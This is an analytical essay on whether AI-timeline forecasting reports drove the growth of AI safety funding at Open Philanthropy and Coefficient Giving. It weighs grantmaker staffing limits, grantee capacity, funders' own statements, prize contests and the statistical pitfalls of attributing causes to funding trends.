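Funding and public concern don't move together in any part of the period. Longtermist grants grew in 2022, before the public had reacted, and stopped growing in the year when concern jumped. From 2024 to 2026, commitments to AI safety grew about sixfold while concern stayed within two points. Only adults under 30 became much more worried in those years, from 39% to 55%, and few of them are major donors. AI kept improving throughout, which fits the growth in funding in 2022 and after 2024 much better than public concern does.

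Flat funding in 2023 is weak evidence against an effect of public attention. Open Philanthropy had just raised its funding bar and had much less capital than a year before, so an increase due to ChatGPT could have offset a cut that would otherwise have happened. Attention could also have taken time to affect funding. A legislator who became interested in AI in 2023 might create work for policy organizations in 2025, once those organizations had hired enough people to do it. Rising prices of AI shares and improvements in AI may also account for some of the growth after 2024.

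Technical progress also limits how much credit we can give the forecasting reports. Open Philanthropy's staff may have learned little from ChatGPT partly because they had read Cotra's work. But without the reports, they would still have seen GPT-4 in March 2023, about two and a half years after Cotra's first draft and seven months after her update. If seeing GPT-4 would have convinced them of the same things, the reports mainly convinced them earlier.

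## Did the hiring of grantmakers and governance staff set the pace of spending?

Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks barely rose in 2023, but its staff grew quickly. Berger described that year's expansion as "more about staffing than funding." If a shortage of staff was limiting grants, a forecast could have convinced Open Philanthropy's leaders in 2022 but not raised its spending until 2024 or later, when it had enough staff to make more grants.

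### Why money can wait for people

Grantmakers have to find each project, check it, argue for it to senior colleagues and later decide whether to renew it. Julian Hazell spent two and a half years on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, which funds work on laws, policies and company practices. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) distinguishes passive from active grantmaking. In passive grantmaking, an applicant sends a proposal, and the grantmaker investigates it and often reshapes it, for example by making the second half of the money depend on milestones. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker spots a gap in the field, sketches an organization that could fill it and looks for a founder. Hazell spent about a third of the job on other work, such as advising grantees and training colleagues.

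Suppose a funder has $100 million to give and four grantmakers. Each can investigate 15 grants a year, and the average grant is $1 million, so the team gives away $60 million. If the donors become much more worried about AI and double the budget, the team still gives away $60 million. Two more grantmakers would raise the total to $90 million, even if nobody's views on AI changed. If ten of each grantmaker's 15 grants are renewals, the original four can take on only 20 new projects a year.

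Open Philanthropy's staff described this kind of shortage in the autumn of 2023. In *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks teams* (2023), the organization told applicants that the teams felt "pinched" and had turned down promising projects because nobody had time to investigate them. Luke Muehlhauser, the head of AI governance, said in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, that everyone on the team was overbooked and constantly turning opportunities down. The technical safety team wanted to open an application form for PhD students, but according to the job descriptions, its two members could not have handled the replies.

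Some of the new hires' work would have improved the grants without adding to total spending. Open Philanthropy also thought it was probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars in ways that more hours of work could correct. For example, if a grantmaker looks closely at a $200,000 project that seemed just good enough to fund and finds that it is worthless, the funder keeps the $200,000.

The complaints continued as the budget grew. Hazell regularly saw proposals that plausibly met the funding bar rejected, or left waiting, because the team was too small. Early in 2026 the governance team paused its open call for proposals, partly to free people for active grantmaking. Most of these accounts come from recruiters or from people who want more colleagues, so they probably overstate the shortage somewhat. But the teams did pause the call and did go without an application form, which supports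 the general picture of a shortage.

### How fast the teams grew

In early 2022 Open Philanthropy planned to hire more than 30 people that year and over 100 within four years. It hired 38 and nearly doubled in size, according to its review of the year.

| Date | Whole organization | AI grantmaking teams |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | roughly 40 to 55 people (implied by later figures) | no single lead for technical safety |
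| October 2023 | over 30 people added since January | technical safety 2, governance 5 |
| March 2024 | about 110 people | — |
| Early 2025 | nearly 150 people | governance 9 |
| 2026 | about 70 more hires planned | — |

In October 2023 Open Philanthropy also had eight people working on community building, by then called capacity building, and five on biosecurity. The hiring round that opened that autumn offered more than 20 roles, about the same as the number of people on those four teams.

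The technical safety team was the smallest. Ajeya Cotra (2023) writes in *New roles on my team* that Nick Beckstead was running a team of three by 2020 or 2021, with part-time help from Asya Bergal. All three left during 2021, and Beckstead went on to run the Future Fund. Karnofsky then handled the larger technical grants, while Bergal took the smaller ones. Cotra took over in late 2022 and worked alone until Max Nadeau joined in October 2023.

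Hiring was slow even with money available. Open Philanthropy's technical roles had attracted about 50 applicants by late October 2023, half as many as its governance roles, and it could not match the salaries at AI companies. Two of its staff said that in earlier rounds, without the top few candidates, they would have hired nobody or far fewer people. In 2024 the organization looked for an experienced outsider to lead technical safety but did not find one. Peter Favaloro, who already worked there, took over late that year (Berger).

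New people also need managers. By November 2025, leadership was an increasingly important bottleneck, according to *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* (Rosenfeld and maura, 2025). Two of the team leads thought it had been a serious mistake not to hire a chief of staff, a generalist who takes on some of a leader's work, much earlier.

### How much money does one grantmaker move?

The figures allow rough estimates for a few teams.

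| Team and period | Grants | People | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, January to October 2023 | about $25M | 1 | $25M |
| Governance, autumn 2023 (target) | over $100M a year | 5 | over $20M |
| Governance, early 2025 (target) | over $150M a year | 9 | about $17M |
| All AI safety funders, 2026 (Hazell's forecast) | over $1B | 30 to 60 | $17M to $33M |

The early 2025 target comes from a job advertisement in which Open Philanthropy called staff capacity "our primary constraint." The governance team moved over $140 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, so it came close to the target. Some members of these teams may not have been grantmakers, which would raise the amount per grantmaker. Hazell's count of 30 to 60 people was an estimate that took 20 minutes.

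Estimates for new recruits are higher. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, Muehlhauser wrote, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

The average amount each grantmaker moves doesn't show how much spending would fall if one left. If one of five grantmakers who each move $20 million leaves, the other four will probably take over the largest and best grants and drop the weakest. Spending would then fall by less than $20 million, and the good done would fall by even less. Something similar happened to the technical safety team in 2021, and its grants rose. Cotra noted that the team recommended roughly $25 million in 2022 and a similar sum in the first ten months of 2023, both considerably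 more than the yearly totals of the preceding years, although fewer people were working on the grants than between 2015 and 2021. A large grant to one research group can take less time than 20 small ones, and a senior person can fit it in alongside another job.

### Was staff the real limit?

In a reply to a critic, Favaloro agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back technical safety grants too much, but said that when Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Berger later said that technical spending had been too slow before 2025 because senior hiring had been difficult and past technical grants had produced disappointing results. The second reason concerns Open Philanthropy's beliefs about the value of the research rather than its staffing. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice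 that better AI models were making the research more productive.

One reader of Muehlhauser's post, who had sometimes worked as a temporary assessor for SFF, objected more sharply that SFF's assessors move millions of dollars after spending a month or two on the applications. The reader named five organizations that could each use another $10 million, and argued that Coefficient Giving could copy SFF's method if it works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't. Another reader posted a rejection email showing that more than 1,500 people had applied to the hiring round, and several asked why Coefficient Giving did not lower its hiring standards.

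Muehlhauser answered that some of those organizations were probably waiting in the queue, while others wanted money from elsewhere to avoid depending on one funder, or could use more money only in ways that fell below the funding bar. The new hires would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which take far more work per dollar than answering applications, the approach SFF's assessors take. Coefficient Giving also kept its hiring bar high, partly because managers' time was scarce.

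The answer is reasonable, but even on that account the limit depends on how carefully the funder wants to work. Coefficient Giving loosened it in 2025 without first hiring many more staff. The technical team published a detailed call for proposals and changed its approval process to move faster. Its grant funding rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving. The whole organization had grown by less than half during 2024, so hiring alone is unlikely to explain the tripling in the team's funding.

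Open Philanthropy chose to keep its standards and recruit, though a funder convinced in early 2023 that very little time was left could have accepted more bad grants in exchange for speed. The staff shortage can explain part of the delay between the forecasting reports and the grants, but Open Philanthropy's willingness to accept that delay suggests that the forecasts had not created much urgency.

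### Could the growth have come from the grantees?

Grants can also rise because more organizations are able to use the money. Open Philanthropy gave this explanation for the growth of its longtermist spending in 2022. Cotra's first year of grants fits it, since most went to groups that did not exist before 2021 or to research that had only recently become feasible.

The research training program MATS took years to grow. Open Philanthropy first granted $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2024 the program was training more than 100 people a year, and by early 2026 it had a few dozen full-time employees. Kairos, which supports university groups and other ways into the field, grew much faster after it began in mid-2024. It announced that it had since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two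 years, had doubled in size in six months, and planned to double again in the next six. That is $25 million a year, about as much as the whole technical safety program recommended in 2022. Open Philanthropy could not have funded Kairos before mid-2024, whatever it believed about AI, because Kairos did not exist.

Governance spending has similar limits. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was looking for someone to specialize in programs that bring talented people into AI governance jobs. A fellowship that places specialists in government offices can spend money only as fast as it finds good candidates and offices willing to host them. Think tanks need experienced policy staff, who are also scarce. By 2026 Coefficient Giving had a separate team for US AI policy, and its *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* describes part of the team's task as strengthening organizations in the field. Coefficient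 Giving was therefore spending money to increase how much the field could later use.

The British and American AI safety institutes mostly spend public money, but they changed what philanthropists could usefully fund. Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do, and both governments were using some of those tests by early 2025. Another grantee organized volunteer engineers to build tests for the British institute. These grants became more valuable once government offices could use the results, even if Open Philanthropy had not changed its forecasts. But the institutes also recruit from the same small group of people, who do not need grants once a government or company employs them. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time on AI safety and security, and Coefficient Giving says MATS alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at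 some government institutes and large AI companies.

Nobody seems to have a good count of the whole field. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post extrapolated McAleese's earlier estimates to about 1,400 full-time workers in the spring of 2026, and a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thought that was too low. Even an exact count would not prove that the field's growth raised grants independently of the funder's beliefs, because the funder's earlier grants had helped to build the field. MATS received its first grant before any of the six forecasting reports appeared, so the reports cannot explain why MATS existed, though they could have influenced decisions to expand it.

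### What prompted the hiring?

Whether hiring counts as a mediator depends on what prompted it, and the answer differs between rounds.

Early in 2022, before the FTX collapse and the release of ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy planned more than 100 hires to match the growth it intended in its grants across all causes. Its staff grew by roughly 100 between then and the end of 2024, so the organization as a whole kept ahead of that plan. The donors' gains in 2021 are a more natural explanation for the plan than forecasts about AI.

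The AI teams followed a different course. Muehlhauser had been unsure of the governance strategy for several years and did not want to hire people into jobs that might disappear. By 2022 there was so much to do that waiting no longer made sense, and Muehlhauser later wished the hiring had started by 2021. The pressure to hire seems to have started building before ChatGPT. Three people, including Hazell, joined through private hiring rounds.

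In spring 2023, Open Philanthropy's listed vacancies were for a lawyer, a people operations assistant and two biosecurity posts. By the end of September it was advertising more than 20 roles on catastrophic risks. It said the extra staff would be valuable mainly because less money was available for this work than a year earlier and because the worldwide boom of interest in AI risk had produced more projects to consider. Both reasons point to the shocks, and neither concerns AI timelines. The listings slightly exaggerate the increase in hiring, because the AI teams were already recruiting privately in the spring and Open Philanthropy later combined several teams' hiring into one public round to save work.

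The FTX collapse also slowed hiring, because Cotra was busy with rescue grants until late January 2023 and began recruiting only after that. The AI boom slowed hiring too, because the companies it enriched competed for the same technical people. In 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that some of its candidates could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at an AI company.

Shorter timelines later became an explicit reason for hiring. In 2026 Coefficient Giving told applicants that there were quite plausibly only a few years left to prepare, and it was recruiting for a team that would work on the projects that mattered most in that case. Muehlhauser wrote that, as timelines shortened, the governance team had moved toward creating new organizations, which needs more staff per dollar. Beliefs about timelines were therefore raising the demand for grantmakers by then, but those beliefs may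 have come from AI progress itself as well as from the forecasts of 2020 to 2023.

An analyst has to separate hiring that the reports caused from hiring that had other causes. If a funder has ten grantmakers who each move $10 million, but would have hired only eight without the reports, then the reports raised spending from $80 million to $100 million. An analyst who adjusts for headcount would find $10 million per grantmaker with or without the reports and wrongly conclude that they had no effect. If ChatGPT prompted the last two hires instead, the same conclusion would be correct. The spending and headcount figures are identical either way, so the analyst has to find out why the funder hired those two people.

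Adjusting for headcount can also give a false result if the reports and ChatGPT both encouraged hiring and ChatGPT also raised grants in other ways. Among years with equal headcounts, ChatGPT would have had less influence on hiring in the years when the reports had more. The reports would then seem to be associated with lower spending, even if they had raised it.

### When the forecaster makes the grants

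By October 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, was leading Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants. Cotra had recommended about $25 million that year and could decide which researchers to approach and what kind of work to ask for. Spending totals would not show this influence if somebody else would have spent the same $25 million on different projects.

There are signs of Cotra's preferences in the technical team's 2023 grantmaking. In the question-and-answer session, the team expected well over half the value of its 2023 grants to come from research that shows dangerous abilities in AI models or shows them developing goals their makers did not intend. Such evidence can inform company and government decisions within a year or two, so funding it fits the view that powerful AI may arrive soon. But newer models had also created opportunities for this research, and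 someone who had never written a forecast might have made similar choices.

It is also unclear whether either shock influenced Cotra's move to grantmaking. Cotra has given both October and November 2022 as the start of that work. If it was October, the move came before both the FTX bankruptcy and ChatGPT. Either way, Open Philanthropy's technical program had lacked a full-time leader since 2021, and Cotra, who had written a well-known report on AI, was an obvious candidate.

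The reports could also influence who applied. Open Philanthropy wanted governance applicants to be broadly sympathetic to the premises of several essays, including Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* and Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series, which draws heavily on the forecasting reports. Applicants could disagree on many details, and staff said the organization had no official view on AI timelines. Hazell mentions Cotra and Muehlhauser among the people who made the job attractive, but also cites running out of savings and having no other offer in AI safety.

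Taking forecasts seriously could also lead people to leave grantmaking. In 2024 Cotra gave up the technical portfolio to track AI progress and plan in case transformative AI arrived within a few years. Karnofsky had already made a similar move, and the AI teams no longer needed his approval for grants. Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith left the organization in 2025, the same year its technical safety grants more than tripled.

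## What did the funders say changed their minds?

The decision-makers' own statements are the next place to look, because grant totals and headcounts don't show why anyone approved them. Moskovitz, whose money paid for most of the grants, gave his reasons in an online comment in February 2023. Karnofsky, Beckstead and several colleagues also gave theirs, some at the time and some years later.

### Moskovitz's three reasons

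In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety*, Karnofsky (2023) announced on 23 February that he would step away for at least three months and that Berger would run the organization alone. Two days later a reader asked whether longtermist giving might fall, since Berger seemed to favor global health. Moskovitz replied the same day that he expected it to rise. He wrote that he, Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger had always made this decision together, and that they were underfunding work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), even without counting the interests of distant future generations.

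He gave two reasons for the underfunding. The Future Fund was gone, and he had "updated towards shorter AI timelines in the past ~5 years." He added that Open Philanthropy had not spent its full theoretical budget the year before anyway.

Moskovitz wrote this a year before Berger announced the plan to double spending on catastrophic risks, so he was not justifying that plan after the fact. The comment shows that beliefs about timelines had reached the person who controlled the money. But Moskovitz did not mention the forecasting reports or any other source for his change of mind. His point about the unspent budget also weakens the case for attributing the increase to timelines, because a funder that is spending less than it planned can spend more without anyone changing their mind.

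### What could a five-year change of mind owe to the reports?

The five years before the comment began in early 2018. Open Philanthropy published the first of the six reports in September 2020, more than halfway through that period, although Moskovitz may have heard about Cotra's work while it was still a draft. OpenAI released GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT during the same five years.

People around Open Philanthropy were also discussing short timelines before any of this. Much of the evidence comes from replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), a post asking insiders to correct its account of what Open Philanthropy had believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI. MacAskill replied that in 2017 a couple of leading AI safety researchers had begun arguing that AGI was about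 five years away, and that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff expected it in 10 to 20 years. That year, Toby Ord asked eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the date by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Their median answer was 2034, 16 years earlier than the date in Cotra's first draft.

The early reports probably would not have shortened anyone's timelines at Open Philanthropy either. The table shows each person's estimate of the probability that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2036. Their definitions differ somewhat, and Beckstead's figure is calculated from his description of his views.

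| Date | Person | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | over 10% |
| September 2020 | Cotra | roughly 15% |
| March 2021 | Davidson | about 8% |
| November 2021 | Karnofsky | at least 10% |
| August 2022 | Cotra | under 50%, with even odds by about 2040 |
| September 2022 | Beckstead | about 13% |
| December 2025 | Karnofsky | over 50% |

By 2021, Karnofsky had seen the reports by Carlsmith and Cotra and the first two by Davidson, and his figure was about the same as in 2016. Both figures are lower bounds, so his estimate could have changed somewhat between them. But he has also written that his views in November 2021 were broadly those he had held for several years. The large change in his forecast came later.

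If Moskovitz was following Karnofsky, he may have spent part of those five years coming to accept a view his adviser already held. Any further change probably dates from 2022, when Cotra published her update and colleagues could already see Davidson's takeoff model. In a reply to the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an engineer who worked on the model wrote that its basic argument had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021.

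A long technical report could have influenced Moskovitz without his reading it, mainly by making his advisers more confident. He has written that he largely defers to Berger on grants. When he considered whether the effective altruism community could choose grants democratically, he agreed that his own research had been shallow, but said that Justin Rosenstein's judgment had meaningfully changed his view. He and Rosenstein founded the software company Asana and had worked together for nearly two decades.

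In April 2024, Moskovitz commented on Karnofsky's *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that fourteen years of giving would have looked very different without Karnofsky's work, particularly in areas like AI that other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned.

### The Future Fund's price for a new forecast

The Future Fund made the most explicit public statement connecting a forecast to a budget. On 23 September 2022 it offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would change its leaders' views about AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that AI might be a "misguided sideshow" or might deserve even more attention, and that learning which was true would change how they allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)."

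| Proposition | Stated probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5M for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | — |

They defined AGI, roughly, as AI that could do any human job at a cost of $25 an hour or less. The probabilities were Beckstead's own, not necessarily those of the rest of the team or its funders. He described his forecast as a probability curve about twice as high at the start of the century as at the end. If that curve is a straight line with 60% of the probability before 2100, it gives just under 20% before 2043, which matches his stated figure, and about 13% before 2036.

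Beckstead drew heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports to explain these numbers, partly because he had worked there and knew them well. He cited Carlsmith for the idea that computers will eventually be able to do what brains do, and Davidson for the probability that follows from the field's track record. In both cases he said he had long held the view and was citing the best write-up of it. He also found Cotra's estimate of the computing power AGI would need close to his own.

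The thresholds were far apart because the fund thought that only large changes would have clear consequences for its work. Yet Cotra had published a change of that size a month earlier. Even odds of transformative AI by about 2040 would have put the probability for 2043 above the 45% threshold. Beckstead knew about the update, and noted in passing that Cotra's timelines had become shorter, but he stayed at 20%. He wrote that AI progress had impressed him enough that he could not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but that no positive argument for such short timelines had moved him far from his other models. (The rules excluded work published before the announcement, so Cotra could not have won with the update.)

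This is one of the few cases where a funder's forecast can be compared with a new report within weeks of its publication. The report barely changed the forecast, although the funder respected the report's author and said that a change in the forecast would matter a great deal. The forecast might have changed more after a few months, but the fund no longer existed by then.

After the bankruptcy, Beckstead added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid and encouraged entrants to send their work to Open Philanthropy instead.

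### The replacement contest

Open Philanthropy promised its own contest ten days after FTX's bankruptcy filing, while its pause on new longtermist grants was still in force. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, explained that many people had already worked on their Future Fund entries and that Open Philanthropy did not want that work to be wasted. The new contest opened in March 2023 with different judges and a much smaller budget. It offered $225,000 across six entries, less than half of what the Future Fund had offered for a large change in one of its probability estimates.

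Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest received 135 submissions. All six winners were more skeptical of AI risk than the judges, according to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One of the two top prizes went to three authors who argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone much richer or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be higher than they were. Several readers replied that investors had not thought about the question.

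When readers asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft answered that the entries had not collectively moved the judges "a ton." He named no grant that the results had affected. Any effect of the winning arguments on the budget would have been to reduce it, but Open Philanthropy later planned to double it. The only documented effect on spending is the prize money, which Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists under potential risks from advanced AI.

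The judges gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on existential risk, which they considered the best recent challenge to their views on AI. Schukraft noted that Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research in December 2022. That grant was 28 times the contest's prize pool, so the contest was a small part of what Open Philanthropy spent on having its forecasts checked.

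Yudkowsky saw the results as predictable. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had given all the money to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, when AI was moving faster than it expected. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy probably would not have run the contest if FTX had not started one and then collapsed, and doubted that it was excited about the entries. On either account, the contest is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy's AI budget depended on its forecasts.

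### Were the reports written to defend a decision already made?

Open Philanthropy prioritized AI well before it published any forecasting report. Its list of key writings on AI begins with a 2015 report on the cause and a 2016 post by Karnofsky explaining the organization's views. In that post, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10%. He said AI would probably have been a focus area without this belief, but that the belief was important for giving AI as much priority as Open Philanthropy planned to.

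By Karnofsky's account in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Open Philanthropy bet on its view of AI before it produced the technical reports. He and his colleagues believed that AI might make this the most important century in history, and the idea was "driving a lot of our decisions" about money and people. But their reasoning existed only in conversations, on whiteboards and in shared documents. He thought it was unhealthy to bet so much on an argument that no skeptic could examine, so Open Philanthropy started a project called worldview investigations to write the argument up, and that project produced the reports.

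Elsewhere Karnofsky gave the research more credit. In the introduction to the same essay series on his blog, he wrote that discussion within effective altruism and "extensive research" by the worldview investigations team had convinced him over the previous few years that humanity faced huge risks and opportunities this century (Cold Takes' *Most important century*). Both statements can be true, because a funder can act on an idea that seems likely enough and then become more certain as colleagues work through the details. But the added certainty is hard to see in a budget, particularly when the funder's stated probability hardly changes.

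Yudkowsky made the charge more harshly. He accepted that the people at Open Philanthropy were earnest, but called their timeline estimates "ultimately self-serving" because he thought these people had not protected their beliefs from the influence of funders and friends.

Some of the reports don't fit this well. Davidson's estimate of about 8% by 2036 was lower than the figure Karnofsky had used to justify the priority in 2016, and a team that only wanted to defend the budget would have had little reason to publish it. Cotra also publicly abandoned the 2050 date after two years. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the Oxford part of the movement, remembered the reports as honest attempts to work out what was true and let others argue with them, though he agreed it was somewhat awkward for a big funder to employ the people who wrote them.

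Even if the reports came after the decision, they could still have affected spending. They were written for skeptics, who could include new staff, other donors and experts whom Open Philanthropy wanted to recruit. The Future Fund cited Davidson's work on explosive growth when it described its interest in AI. A priority is also easier to cut when assets halve if nobody can defend it in writing. The reports may have protected a budget that already existed, in which case there would be no visible increase in spending.

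### Would longer or shorter timelines have changed the grants?

Yudkowsky mainly complained that the reports had too much influence, and in the wrong direction. He thought Cotra's 2050 median and Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% for AI catastrophe were "in control of funding." He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that views like these would shape MIRI's chances of a grant. If he is right, the early reports may have lowered funding for people who expected AI to arrive sooner.

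Several people who dealt with Open Philanthropy disagreed. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI on an Open Philanthropy grant accepted that the organization's typical view in 2020 was roughly a 30-year median timeline and a 10% chance of ruin. But he did not think these beliefs had made much difference to its technical grants, because funders almost always want to act on shorter timelines, where they have more influence. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another grantee, thought most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than the typical view.

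A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose work aimed at AI arriving within 15 years does 10 units of good if AI arrives by then, and work aimed at a later arrival does 1 unit if AI arrives later. If the funder puts the chance of early arrival at 10%, the first kind of work is worth 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 and the second 1 × 0.90 = 0.9. If a report raises the funder's estimate to 15%, the values become 1.5 and 0.85. The funder prefers the first kind either way, so it would choose the same projects. But that work is now worth 50% more, which could justify a bigger budget.

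Karnofsky, replying to Yudkowsky, explained his own decisions in a similar way. He had thought a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action. If a 10% chance was already enough, a report that raised it to 15% would not have changed much. He usually wanted to spend only as much effort on predicting any one quantity as good decisions required. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent considerable time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. As in 2023, he did not think that short timelines called for spending money as fast as possible.

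Cotra's model did change the mind of at least one reader, although he was not a funder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, replaced the inputs he disagreed with in the model's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Cotra's own inputs had given 2050. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to the intuitions they already have. A funder therefore could not tell from the model alone whether time was short, and readers could use it to support quite different budgets.

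### How much weight can the statements bear?

The best testimony was written around the time of the decisions. Moskovitz wrote before the 2023 budget was complete, and Karnofsky's 2016 post predates all the reports. Most of the replies to Yudkowsky date from December 2025, when AI progress had made short timelines look right and preparing for them look wise. The 2016 post supports Karnofsky's later account of how important he considered timelines, but not his account of how he used the reports.

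Some of the speakers also had interests in what they were saying. Moskovitz was reassuring a reader who feared that a new chief executive would cut funding for causes many people on the forum worked on. Shlegeris and the former grantee had received Open Philanthropy money. Karnofsky's wife is the president of Anthropic and held shares in OpenAI, so by 2023 his household stood to gain if AI succeeded, though Anthropic did not exist when he first argued that AI might come soon.

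Actions that require a sacrifice deserve more weight. Karnofsky left the top job at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, partly because he thought transformative AI might arrive within the decade, though he put the chance below 50%. But he told a reader that he also left because of the opportunities he saw and Open Philanthropy's stage of development, and its leaders had been discussing how it could run without him since 2018.

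Open Philanthropy also had no official view on timelines, so no one person's change of mind would settle the question. Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that his own judgment of what would happen if anyone built superintelligence dates from 2010. A report could have persuaded some program officers without changing Muehlhauser's view.

Moskovitz did not say how much each of his three reasons mattered. If each justified part of the increase, then shorter timelines were responsible for some of the money, and the reports might deserve some credit for that portion. If any one reason would have been enough, the increase would have happened without the reports, even if Moskovitz had learned everything he knew about timelines from them. His remark that the budget was underspent "even aside from that" fits the second reading slightly better, but he was answering a quick question and may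 not have considered the difference.

Beliefs also do not automatically determine budgets. In an Open Philanthropy Q&A in February 2021, Cotra said she was trying to estimate how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" could reduce. A reliable estimate would have let Open Philanthropy compare AI grants with global health grants and revise the split whenever a forecast changed. Two years later, Karnofsky still did not trust such estimates enough to use them for the funding bar.

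The increase that Moskovitz expected in February 2023 did not happen that year. He had changed his mind, and he was one of the four people who set the budget, but the higher bar and the shortage of grantmakers still held spending down.

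## How large an effect of the reports is still possible?

Moskovitz's comment shows that beliefs about timelines had reached the main donor, but it gives no amount. Some rough accounting can narrow the range. Write Δ*F* for the change in yearly AI safety funding between two dates. Then

Δ*F* = *R* + *S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₙ + *I*

where *R* is the effect of the forecasting reports, each *S* is the effect of one shock acting alone, and *I* is the interactions, the extra (or missing) money when several causes act at once. Suppose a report persuades a funder to raise AI's share of a $100 million budget from 10% to 20%, which adds $10 million. If the budget halves in the same year, the higher share adds only $5 million. The other $5 million belongs to neither cause alone.

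Grant databases give only Δ*F*. Some interactions may also operate through the funders' earlier grants. Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 credited those grants with helping to raise awareness of AI risks.

### What goes wrong when a shock is left out

Suppose an analyst compares funding before and after the reports. The true relationship is

*F* = *α* + *βX* + *γZ* + *ε*

*F* is funding in a given year, *X* is 0 before the reports and 1 after them, *Z* is a shock such as the fall in the donors' assets, and *ε* is everything else. The analyst wants *β*, the effect of the reports. If the analyst leaves *Z* out, the estimate will on average be

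*b* = *β* + *γδ*, with *δ* = Cov(*X*, *Z*) / Var(*X*)

The error, *γδ*, is called omitted-variable bias. It equals the shock's effect on funding (*γ*) times how much larger the shock was after the reports than before them (*δ*). It is zero only if the shock didn't affect funding or was equally large in both periods. If several shocks are omitted, their errors add up.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the reports raised yearly funding by $10 million, ChatGPT raised it by $20 million and the loss of assets lowered it by $25 million, all in the same years. The comparison would show a rise of $5 million. It would show the same rise if the reports had done nothing and ChatGPT had added $30 million.

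The direction of the error depends on whose money the analyst counts.

| Event left out | Open Philanthropy's own figures | The field's total |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund opens (2022) | Hides a report effect | Inflates it |
| Future Fund collapses | Inflates it through rescued grantees, hides it through the higher bar | Hides it |
| Donors' assets fall (2022) | Hides it | Hides it |
| Donors' assets recover (2023 on) | Inflates it | Inflates it |
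| ChatGPT and later AI progress | Inflates it | Inflates it |
| Hiring that the reports did not cause | Inflates it | Inflates it, but less if the recruits came from other funders |

Checking both totals helps account for the Future Fund, where money moved between funders, but not for donor assets, ChatGPT or AI progress, which move both totals in the same direction.

### Looking for a break in the trend

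Researchers who evaluate a new law or health campaign often use an *interrupted time series*. They fit a trend to the years before the change and compare later years with a continuation of that trend. In its usual form,

*F*ₜ = *p* + *qt* + *uD*ₜ + *v*(*t* − *T*)*D*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

where *T* is the date of the change, *D* is 0 before it and 1 after it, *u* is the sudden jump and *v* is the change in slope. The method assumes that nothing else altered the series at about the same date. Methodologists call a violation of this assumption a *history* problem, and their usual remedy is to add a second series that went through the same events without the change under study.

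Apart from history, the effect is hard to estimate because the reports came out over more than two years, so there is no single *T*, and because the trend before them is hard to pin down. ProPublica's figures for Good Ventures show how much the choice of trend matters. The foundation paid out $18 million in the year to June 2016 and $151 million in the year to June 2020, the last full year before Carlsmith's report. A straight line through those two points reaches about $285 million in the year to June 2024. Good Ventures paid out $377 million that year, so the reports would seem to have added more than $90 million. But payments had been growing by about 70% a year, and at that rate they would have reached nearly $1.3 billion, so the reports would seem to have cut giving by almost $900 million.

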